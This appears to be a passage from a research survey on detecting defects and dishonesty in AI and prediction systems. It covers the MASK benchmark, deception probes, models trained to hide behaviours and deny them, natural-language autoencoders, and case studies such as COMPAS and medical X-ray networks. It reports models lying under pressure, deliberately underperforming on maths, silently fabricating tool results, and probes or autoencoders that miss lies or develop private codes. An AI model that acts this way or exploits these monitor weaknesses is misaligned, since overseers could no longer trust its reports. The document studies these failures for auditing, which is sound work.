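Karvonen and colleagues allowed the predictor only to read activations. If it could have edited the prompt, it could have run the experiment instead of predicting the result, and changing the activations would have been nearly the same. The test therefore excluded steering and similar methods, which may be more informative about causes. The highest possible score is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

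Karvonen and colleagues also accept that the task is a proxy. Anyone who can query a model can make the edit and see what happens, so nobody needs a tool for these questions. Tools would be most valuable where no clean edit exists, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. The researchers regard failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for the harder ones. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because every cause in their test was in the prompt, where the predictor could read it. A tool that adds nothing there might still reveal a cause that appears nowhere in the conversation.

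## Tests of honesty, lie detectors and readings of internal activity

A paired-input test can also check honesty. The tester asks a model about the same fact twice, once neutrally and once in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, and compares the answers. Honesty depends on what the model believes, which nobody can look up, so the tester has to use the neutral answer as a proxy for that belief.

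### How MASK tests for lies

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 test cases built on this principle. Each case has a proposition with one point left open, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a prompt that pushes the model to misstate that point. The prompt might, for instance, ask the model to draft a press statement for someone the truth would embarrass.

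The test runs the pressure prompt once and records the model's statement, $S$. It then asks about the fact neutrally three times. For a yes-or-no proposition, it adds two related questions whose answers should fit the first. If all the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, $B$. If they don't, the model has no stable belief on the point, and the case cannot count as a lie. A second language model notes how each answer settles the open point, and a program compares these notes with each other and with the truth, $T$:

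$$\text{lie: } S \neq B, \qquad \text{inaccurate belief: } B \neq T.$$

Suppose the proposition is that a ferry crossing takes more than two hours, but it actually takes 90 minutes. The model learned from an old timetable and answers "more than two hours" to every neutral question. The ferry company then instructs it to make the crossing sound quick. If the model still tells a passenger "more than two hours", $S = B$, and MASK marks the answer as honest although it is false. If it says "less than two hours", the answer is true, but $S \neq B$ and MASK marks it as a lie. A test of factual accuracy would mark the first answer wrong and the second right.

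The honesty score on Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *MASK*, is the share of cases in which the model does not lie. Cases where the model dodges the question or has no stable belief therefore raise the score, and they make up about 25% to 35% of the total. A model that scores 95% may have said what it believed in only about two-thirds of cases.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

In the first round of tests, in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of cases, GPT-4o in 45% and Grok 2 in 63%. Some later models do much better. On the leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished cases, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3% for honesty when it reasons before answering. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model 95.4%, compared with 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. (Anthropic's figures may not be exactly comparable with the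 leaderboard's.)

Newer models are not always more honest. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models and more often followed instructions to lie.

Ren and colleagues found no honesty benefit from size either. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation, because small models less often answer neutral questions consistently, and MASK does not count a model as lying if it has no stable belief.

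Ren and colleagues checked the automatic verdicts by labelling 150 cases by hand, and the two sets agreed 86.4% of the time. Because about one verdict in seven is open to dispute, a gap of two or three points between models means little. They also asked GPT-4o whether it had told the truth, after it had answered both with and without pressure. Its replies matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases. This partly supports calling these answers lies, although the check relies on the honesty of the model being tested.

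### Lies that MASK cannot catch

MASK looks only for explicit falsehoods, so the bank's assistant that quotes only the three happiest borrowers would pass.

MASK also relies on the model answering honestly when it isn't under pressure. If a model gives the same false answer in every setting, $S$ and $B$ match and MASK scores it as honest. A model that always protects a secret would behave this way, as AuditBench's models do when they deny their planted behaviours. MASK is therefore better at catching models that lie under pressure than models that lie consistently.

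Ren and colleagues built the intent to deceive into their scenarios and did not check whether the model had it. About half of the disinformation prompts contain an explicit request for the false claim. A model that complies may be lying to the text's eventual readers, or it may be doing what a ghostwriter does for a client. MASK counts this as lying, which is reasonable for a press statement that would mislead readers, but the classification depends on a judgment about what honesty requires.

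### How a deception probe works

To catch a model that never answers honestly, an auditor needs evidence other than its answers. A deception probe is a simple classifier that looks for signs of lying in a model's activations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to make one. Researchers instruct the model to pretend to be an honest person and feed it the start of a statement, such as "The blue whale is the…", as if the model were writing it. They then repeat this with the same statement but tell the model to pretend to be a deceptive person, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe cannot learn to recognise false statements instead of the intention to make them.

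From a few hundred such examples, the probe learns a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$. For a new answer with average activations $a$, it computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}},$$

which is close to 1 if the activations resemble those recorded under the deceptive instruction. The user picks a threshold and investigates answers that score above it.

Such probes often raise false alarms on fiction and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues cite a study in which a probe of this family was better at separating factual recall from other tasks, such as writing science fiction, than at separating lies from honest answers. The training examples make this likely because the model plays a deceptive person in them, so the probe could learn to detect either the deceit or the acting.

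How often probes miss a lie depends on the kind of lie. Natarajan and colleagues tested probes for Google's small Gemma 2 9B model on ten sets of answers. They measured the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Answers tested | Standard probe | Best of the specialised probes |
|---|---|---|
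| Lies that the prompt asks for outright | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation (from MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating an earlier falsehood (from MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately failing a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about well-known facts under pressure (from MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

On well-known facts, the standard probe did worse than guessing because it tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. The specialised probes were trained on instructions about particular kinds of dishonesty, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. The right-hand column shows the best of them for each set, chosen after seeing the results, so some of the improvement is probably luck. A single probe that Natarajan and colleagues chose beforehand, using separate examples, averaged only 0.721.

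A probe trained on part of one set and tested on the rest had an AUC of at least 0.993 for nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore differ between the honest and deceptive answers in each set. But the probe may have picked up a cue that exists only in that set, a shortcut like the hospital tag on the X-rays.

Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and use a probe made for it. This is sensible for a company with a specific concern, such as a sales assistant that conceals fees, but less useful against a model that lies for a reason nobody has anticipated.

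### The shortage of labelled lies

All these scores depend on each answer being correctly labelled as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues had pointed out that such labels require claims about a model's beliefs and goals, and in 2025 they argued that good labels are very scarce. The lies that matter most would come from a highly capable model with harmful aims of its own, and researchers have no collection of such lies.

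Researchers testing lie detectors have to use substitutes for real lies, and each can be mislabelled. One option is to tell a model to lie, but a model playing a character may adopt the character's beliefs while it plays the part, which would make its false answer sincere. Another is to train a model to give false answers, but a model trained to call the sky green might come to believe it, or might produce the words as a reflex with no belief either way. If a detector does not flag such an answer, the benchmark records a miss, though the detector may be right. A detector can also score well by recognising role-play instead of lying.

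In *Did you lie?* (June 2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to produce better labels. They first examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For example, one had been trained to secretly treat the user as a woman, but on new tasks where the user's gender mattered, it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

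### Thirteen models with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, with seven different hidden behaviours among them. Some models have hidden information about the user's gender, some invent citations, and some do badly at maths questions in English but not in other languages. All of them deny their hidden behaviour when asked.

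The researchers checked the beliefs in two ways. They kept only answers in which the model's chain of thought clearly showed the belief that its final answer denied, and they gave the gender and maths models tasks that draw on the belief without asking about it. For example, translating "I went to the bakery" into French requires a verb ending that depends on whether the speaker is a woman. The gender models used the trained gender in 60% of such tasks for the older version of Qwen and 78% for the newer one. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

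They tested four detectors:

- A judge, another language model, reads the whole conversation, including the chain of thought.
- The standard probe works much like the one described above.
- The "did you lie?" probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at the moment it answers yes or no.
- The unrelated-questions detector asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie, and looks for a telltale pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes or no.

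The table compares lies a model was prompted to tell with lies that came from training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly judged honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
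| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This score overstates its accuracy, because Cooney and colleagues had discarded every answer whose chain of thought did not show the hidden belief. They acknowledge this bias and the underlying problem that showing a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. A test set with verified beliefs can therefore only contain lies that some method can detect.

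The standard probe distinguished lies from honest answers better than its balanced accuracy suggests. Its AUC of 0.75 means that it tended to give lies higher scores. But the researchers had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers, and that threshold was wrong for these models. An auditor could move it, but would need labelled lies from the model under investigation to know where to put it.

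Training was not the only cause of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to make a model keep the user's gender secret, the standard probe and the unrelated questions still did little better than chance. Those two detectors apparently work poorly on that kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably caused its drop.

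### Larger models and rare lies

Cooney and colleagues also compared 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They instructed each model to answer trivia questions honestly or to lie, using only questions it answered correctly when asked neutrally. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Earlier results had raised the concern that probes would fail as models improved, but evidently they don't for lies told on instruction. Nobody has made the same comparison for lies that models were trained to tell, which accounted for most of the detectors' failures.

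Headline detection rates can be unreliable. The standard probe was originally reported to catch at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it.

The rarity of lies matters even more than that correction. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are lies. A probe that catches 73% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers would flag 73 lies and 999 honest answers, so only about one flag in 15 would be a lie. If the probe caught the original 96% of lies, it would be about one in 11. A team that can investigate a thousand answers might still find the probe useful. Cooney and colleagues think that detectors may help as one of several auditing tools, but that none can yet support a statement such as "we are 95% sure that this model does not believe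 it has this goal".

### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in ordinary English without needing labelled examples of lies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2026, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) sets out how it works.

An NLA consists of two altered copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes four or five short fragments about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those fragments and tries to rebuild the activation. If its attempt is $\hat{h}$, the rebuilding error is

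$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor is trained to reduce this error directly, while the verbaliser gets a higher reward when its words lead to a smaller error. A small error doesn't require readable English, so the developers first train both copies on summaries that Claude has written of the text leading up to each activation. Later they penalise the verbaliser for straying too far from that style.

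The usual measure of success compares the error with that of a system that ignores its input and always returns the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models score about 0.6 to 0.8.

### Good rebuilding with false claims

Suppose a model reads a letter from a man in Leeds who is furious with his bank about a late fee. The verbaliser describes the model's activation as "angry complaint to a bank, late fee, customer in Bristol". If most of the activation reflects the anger, the bank and the fee, the reconstructor can rebuild it almost perfectly from this description. The wrong city adds very little reconstruction error, so training does little to correct the mistake.

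*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how often specific claims in the descriptions from a published NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B make no difference to their score. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then changed 1,517 claims, one at a time, to false alternatives, and the score fell noticeably for only about 2% of them. The other claims may still be true, but the good score is not evidence for them. The 2% is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. A related check recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even if the test missed nine out of ten of the claims that mattered, 80% of all the claims tested would still make no difference.

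The pair can also develop a private code. For example, the verbaliser might write "red" whenever a price is high, and the reconstructor might learn to read it that way. Dingeto trained five NLAs on artificial stories and market listings whose content was known exactly, and all five developed such codes. An auditor can counter this by replacing the reconstructor with one that was not trained on the verbaliser's output. When Dingeto did this, the share of coded claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

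Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that no rebuilding score can rule out this kind of problem. If the words "honest" and "deceptive" were swapped in every description, and an added step swapped them back before the reconstructor read them, every rebuilt activation and every score would stay the same, but a human reader would get the opposite account. The proof covers any consistent relabelling. In practice, the training on Claude's summaries makes such a complete swap unlikely.

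Denamganaï therefore also tested what a reader can learn from real descriptions. For each of about 95 conversations, a program wrote a short true account and several fluent alternatives with one or two claims changed. A language model then ranked the accounts using only the NLA's description of an activation. Its score was scaled so that 0% is its performance with a description from the wrong conversation and 100% is a perfect ranking. It scored 12% for one monitored model and about 25% for the other, compared with 92% to 100% when it was given the conversation itself. Private codes did not explain the low scores. The descriptions were much more useful for recognising which conversation an account belonged to, with scores of 58% to 74% for the first model, depending on how they were used.

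This fits how NLAs are trained. A description has to identify one activation, and a rough idea of the subject is often enough. The description never has to rule out an account that is nearly right, but an auditor needs it to do so to tell whether a model knew that a fee existed or only suspected it.

### Audits with known answers

Even so, NLAs have helped find defects. Šekrst and Geld recount that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated an English-speaking user as Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian although nothing in the prompt suggested it. This led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. The researchers could look at the data and see the fault, so the descriptions did not have to be right in every detail.

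Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built audits with known answers. In one, Qwen3-8B had to work out a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. It was nearly always more accurate when it read a natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations evidently held knowledge that the model did not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, using the text alone, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B was in either case. An auditor with access to a much stronger model might therefore not need the NLA, but this option is unavailable when the model under audit is the strongest there is.

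In another audit, Bazzani and Mossing looked for silent fabrication by giving Qwen3-8B clerical tasks, such as checking a status or finding a citation, with a broken tool that made the tasks impossible. They kept the cases in which the model made up a result and did not disclose this. They then used the NLA to describe the activations from the invented passage, and had a judge check the descriptions for signs that the model internally represented the result as made up, such as the words "mock license records". Some descriptions contained such signs. Averaging the activations over a longer stretch of text made the signs more common, until the stretch became longer than the invented passage.

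That is encouraging, because an auditor who saw only the model's answer would have no warning. However, the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this audit to compare versions of the NLA. The audit also does not measure false alarms, since they kept only the fabrications, so an NLA that described every record as "mock" would have scored perfectly.

### When more training makes descriptions worse

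Bazzani and Mossing tracked their audits over 500 rounds of training. In the first 100 rounds, performance improved on every test. After that, the rebuilding error, which is a proxy for the quality of the descriptions, kept falling, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a maths answer. One likely reason is that a verbaliser can do well at rebuilding by repeating the text that the model has just read, which leaves less room for what the model has inferred from it.

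They also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, with another language model as the judge. This made the descriptions more accurate when it was limited to a short final stage of training, but when it was used throughout, the verbaliser learned to be vague. The judge could check only claims about the text, such as its subject. It couldn't check claims that the model was trying to hide something, which are the kind an auditor most wants to trust.

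Researchers disagree about whether a model's activations contain information about how a hint affected its answer. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLAs reveal that a misleading mark beside an option caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor a better design helped. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done otherwise, citing CHIVE, in which NLAs and similar tools failed to improve predictions. Denamganaï, however, found this information in the activations of both models studied. A linear probe could detect whether a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

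Dingeto's solution is to train the monitored model itself so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. A simple probe can then check what the verbaliser writes about them. In a small model of 160 million parameters, an independent probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without this training. It still flagged false claims (0.95) when an adversary had edited the descriptions to get a good rebuilding score. The developer has to choose the facts in advance and know the right answers during training. That is possible for the words in a document, but for a model's beliefs it requires the labels that Smith and colleagues found hard to get.

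Other researchers check a description by intervening in the model. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a model faced a task that rewarded even numbers, and its NLA described it as aware of this. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. The model's choices changed accordingly, and the researchers concluded that the description had revealed a belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added difference may have worked like a new instruction in the prompt. The experiment shows that the altered activity affects the choice, but not whether that activity is a belief, a memory of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs, because the model would respond to the change in the same way in each case.

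## Case reports: defects found in published and deployed prediction systems

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model, which learned readable rules, found that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule matched the records because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send asthma patients home would have denied them the care that had lowered their risk.

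The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient. But Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the project kept the networks out of its planned clinical trial. The researchers knew ways to repair the asthma problem, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, because they could correct that weight by hand.

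The researchers inferred the neural networks' defect from the readable model, which was trained on data from the same patients, and did not observe it directly in the networks. The usual accuracy test could not have exposed it, because asthma patients in the test data, like those in the training data, had received intensive care.

Two decades later, Caruana's team returned to 14,199 of these patients with a model that is both accurate and readable. It computes the probability of death $p$ from

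$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where each $f_j$ is a curve for one fact about the patient and each $f_{ij}$ covers a selected pair of facts. A doctor can look at every curve and redraw it. If asthma contributed −0.3, for example, it would lower a 10% risk to 7.6%, and setting the term to zero would restore the 10%. The model's AUC was 0.858, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which is much harder to read.

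The model learned the asthma pattern again. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and aggressive treatment is the cause here too, but they did not confirm it. Confirmation matters because it is easy to find a plausible explanation for almost any bump in a curve. For example, they suggest that a jump in predicted risk at age 67 may reflect retirement, and that another at 86 may reflect chance or a difference in how doctors treat the very old.

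### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Medical images can carry the same kind of misleading information in a form that is harder to read. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

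Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would therefore have scored 0.861 on the first test. Another network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right.

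The drop in Indiana is weak evidence on its own, because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia. Zech and colleagues therefore ran a more convincing experiment, in which they trained networks on equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals, kept the total number of pneumonia cases fixed, and varied only where the cases came from.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
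|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored in the ordinary test and the worse it did elsewhere. Training and testing at a single hospital would not necessarily prevent this, because a network could also distinguish Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency ones without error. The researchers later learned that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images had inverted colours.

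Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, looked for this problem in their own network. It detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78 on ordinary test data. But networks could also predict the scanner model perfectly from the X-rays, and facts about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner used and whether the order was marked urgent, predicted fractures better (AUC 0.89) than the image.

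To separate these clues from the fracture itself, they kept the 207 X-rays with fractures and changed the healthy ones used for comparison. The AUC was 0.77 with healthy patients picked at random and 0.76 with healthy patients of similar age and sex. Matching also on weight, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67, and adding the scanner and other hospital variables lowered it to 0.52, about the same as guessing. At nearly the same threshold, the network wrongly flagged 49 of the 209 randomly picked healthy X-rays and 128 of the 204 fully matched ones.

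Using a patient's traits can be reasonable, since a recent fall does make a fracture more likely. But a radiologist who already knows about the fall may count it twice, once from the notes and once through the network's score. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a reader who combines the notes and the score without allowing for the overlap. This reader's AUC was 0.84, slightly lower than the 0.86 of a model trained on both together.

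They also ran the matched test on another team's hip-fracture network. The network's AUC was 0.99 on both random and matched patients, so not every model fails the test, although fewer variables were available for matching.

During the pandemic, many papers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and their colleagues were suspicious because X-rays of patients with COVID-19 often came from one dataset and X-rays of patients without it from another, so a network could succeed by learning to tell the datasets apart. They trained networks on such data. Accuracy stayed high on held-out images from the original data but fell by half on images from elsewhere, according to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where they worked.

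Once the defect was evident, heat maps helped to describe it by suggesting what the networks were using, including text markers and the corners of the image. Janizek warned that a system can appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that problems become clear only over many. At least one of the models studied, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but the Allen School could not determine whether doctors used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, mainly because doctors had a laboratory test.

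### A horse classifier that read the label

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used heat maps to compare two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years. Both classifiers recognised horses very well. But on some pictures, the neural network's heat map marked the horse and rider, while the older type of classifier's heat map marked the lower left corner.

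That corner contained a source tag, a line of text naming where the photograph came from. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers cut it out, the older classifier's confidence in "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These edits confirmed that the older classifier relied on the tag, as the heat map had suggested.

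The neural network also had a defect, which people missed when they inspected its heat maps for all 20 kinds of object. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had filled in the borders. On pictures of aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed this only after a program had grouped the heat maps by pattern. They confirmed it by filling the borders differently, which strongly affected the network's answers.

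This comparison is unusually informative because the same people read the same explanations in two ways. The heat maps contained the evidence, but a person looking at them one at a time did not see a pattern spread thinly over many pictures.

### COMPAS and two true descriptions

A single odd example seldom reveals a fairness defect. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. ProPublica obtained two years of scores through a public records request, matched them to criminal records, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results for 7,214 defendants, counting medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

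| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS had passed an earlier check by its developer, Northpointe, which measured how often the score ranked a defendant who reoffended above one who did not. The figure was 69% for white defendants and 67% for Black defendants. ProPublica also found nearly equal figures on this measure. The measure counts all mistakes together, so it can be equal for two groups even if one group's mistakes are mostly false alarms and the other's are mostly missed reoffenders.

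Northpointe pointed to the last row of the table. *Response to ProPublica*, which the company published under its later name, equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias and argues that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity. ProPublica and Northpointe both described the data correctly. As explained earlier, groups with different rates of reoffending generally cannot have equal values in all three rows.

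In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If both groups had the average values for all defendants in the second and third rows, this difference alone would still put the first row at about 42% and 26%. Roughly three-quarters of the gap in that row would remain, though this doesn't make it acceptable.

The analysis itself contained mistakes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the dataset included too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This changes the third row, because the people rated higher risk include both reoffenders and others. It has little effect on the first two rows, because each counts only people with the same outcome. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica acknowledges a smaller error in another analysis, where time periods overlapped for four of 10,985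 defendants, and explains that this did not affect the result.

Neither correction addresses a deeper problem, that the data record arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the apparent reoffending reflects policing, and a score that predicts arrests well may still be unfair. The dispute led to no correction that both sides accepted.

### When the model predicts the wrong thing well

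A commercial algorithm for American health systems had a similar problem with its target, and this time researchers had the data to measure the problem. The algorithm selected patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but it predicted what each patient's care would cost.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The relevant fairness condition is calibration, which requires Black and white patients with the same score to have the same average outcome. Calibration does not specify which outcome to compare. A good predictor of cost can be calibrated for cost, but this algorithm was clearly not calibrated for illness. At the score where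 patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

The reason is that the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Across the sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients but cost only 12% more. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

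By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Accuracy tests had not exposed the problem because they compared predicted cost with actual cost. A proof that the score ignored recorded race would not have exposed it either, because the bias came from the choice to predict cost. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that the researchers began working with the developer on a remedy after the study. Obermeyer called for developers to run basic audits before a product reaches patients.

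### A benchmark with too few dark-skinned women

Companies that sold face-analysis software could also cite good test results. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two standard collections of faces and found that 79.6% of the people in the first and 86.2% in the second had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first and 7.4% of the second.

Such a collection can hide a defect. Suppose a classifier misjudges 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of everyone else. If darker-skinned women make up 4.4% of the test set, its overall error rate is 2.3%, which looks excellent.

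Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They used it to test three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The people in the photographs faced the camera with a neutral expression or a smile, so awkward poses do not explain the errors.

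The three companies reduced these errors fairly quickly. In a 2019 follow-up audit, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found that the companies' new versions had cut the error rate for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. This kind of defect is easier to correct than the one in COMPAS because everyone agrees that fewer errors are better.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

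Amsterdam tried to find such problems before using a model. Its program, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications to investigate for errors or fraud. In 2025, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project. The city had chosen an interpretable model, left out nationality and other sensitive facts, and tested for bias. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than others, so the developers gave some training cases more weight, which narrowed the gap.

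In Amsterdam's live pilot in 2023, the model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The city abandoned the project. It had done most of what researchers recommend, but its tests on past cases did not predict how the model would treat new applicants. The pilot did reveal the problem before the city relied on the model for all its decisions.

### How the defects came to light

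| System | Defect | First suspicion | Confirmation | Earlier checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia risk models | Asthma lowers predicted risk | A rule in a readable model | Knowledge of how hospitals treated these patients | Accuracy on held-out records |
| Pneumonia X-ray network | Used signs of the hospital | Concern about tests within one hospital system | Controlled changes to pneumonia rates | Accuracy on held-out X-rays |
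| Hip-fracture network | Used patient and scanner data | Earlier work on hospital clues | Test on matched patients | Accuracy on held-out X-rays |
| COVID-19 X-ray networks | Used markers and image corners | The way researchers had combined datasets | Outside X-rays, then explanations | Accuracy on held-out X-rays |
| Horse classifier | Used a source tag | Heat maps | Removing and adding the tag | Accuracy on a public benchmark |
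| Aeroplane classifier | Used the filled-in border | Automatic grouping of heat maps | Changing the border | Benchmark accuracy and manual inspection of heat maps |
| COMPAS | Unequal error rates (whether this is a defect is disputed) | Public concern and a lack of studies on race | Comparison with later arrests | The developer's ranking accuracy, overall and by race |
| Health-care algorithm | Predicted cost in place of need | Concern about racial bias in such tools | Comparison with medical records | Accuracy in predicting cost |
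| Face-analysis programs | Many errors on darker-skinned women | Unbalanced benchmarks | A balanced set of faces | Benchmarks with mostly lighter-skinned people |
| Smart Check | Wrongly flagged some groups more often | The city's own monitoring | A live pilot | Bias tests on past cases |

In only three of these ten cases did people first suspect a defect because of an explanation or a readable model. In most of the others, they already had a reason to distrust the data. They then confirmed nearly all the defects using new data or altered inputs. The asthma case is the exception, because nobody could ethically withhold intensive care from patients to see what would happen.

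We looked for cases where formal verification was the first to find a defect in a deployed prediction system, and found none. Fairify found fairness violations, but not in deployed systems. The lack of cases is only weak evidence against formal verification, because it requires a model's weights, which companies rarely release, so few people have been able to try it on deployed systems.

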